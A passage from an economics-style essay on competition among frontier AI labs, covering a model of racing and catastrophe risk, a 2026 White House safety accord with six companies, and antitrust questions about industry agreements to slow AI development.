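More developers could also try more approaches to safety. Nobody yet knows which methods will keep very capable AI under control, and ten labs with different ideas are more likely to find a good one than two labs. Gan's model has no way for one lab's safety research to protect another, so it leaves out this benefit. But the benefit shrinks as the labs become more alike. If investors copy one another's beliefs about how to build AI, they may fund ten labs that all try the same thing.

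Competition can also discourage safety research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argued that frontier developers do too little of it because the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to rivals. A developer keeps less of the benefit when it has more rivals. Trout also expects overconfidence and a "winner's curse" in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. The term comes from auctions, where the most optimistic bidder tends to win and so pays too much. In a crowded AI industry, the developer that most underestimates the danger may similarly be the first to release a dangerous model.

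In one case in Gan's model, the number of labs doesn't affect how fast they go. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each lab's research would speed up all the others, so labs would choose the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. The new labs that release their models' weights are sharing a finished model, which is much less than sharing the research behind it.

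### Agreements among a few companies

A small number of developers should find it easier to agree on a slower pace. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint can even lead its rivals to slow down, depending on the number of labs. When one of N labs slows a little, the others also slow if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is less. With two labs that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. It is 3 with three labs, 8 with four and 15 with five.

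Larger acts of restraint have a limited effect even with three labs. If one lab cut its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, but it would fall to 6 percent if all three followed the rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, rivals should slow down whenever one company convincingly commits to slowing down.

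In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Their concern is reasonable, because a limit on research speed would make it harder for a newcomer to catch up, and investors who expected one might stop funding newcomers.

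On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on each company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though the White House was considering whether to make it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

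Gan concluded that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The accord could still make the race safer if its audits led companies to do more safety research. In the model, when three labs are racing, raising the share of computing each uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk from 75 to about 54 percent, even though the labs respond by racing faster. Removing one of the three labs lowers the risk by about the same amount. A government that can't or won't limit the number of developers may therefore get a similar benefit from safety requirements.

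Neither the new AI labs nor any Chinese developer signed the accord. If investors' enthusiasm brought one of the new labs to the frontier, the signatories would have to persuade it to join. They would also have to persuade it to join any agreement about speed, which is harder to keep because a single company could gain a lead by secretly breaking it.

Agreements between competitors can also break the law. On 18 September, eleven days before the White House ceremony, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the subscribers regard the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety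 work needn't wait for one. Executives who publicly support the same policy haven't necessarily agreed on anything, just as investors who buy the same shares haven't necessarily copied each other.

The accord may raise similar problems, because the signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards. Gan pointed out that the Justice Department judges qualifying standard-setting and joint research by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. He suggested treating agreements about safety or the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An agreement on pace would be a difficult case, because it wouldn't fix prices but would make customers wait longer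 for better models.
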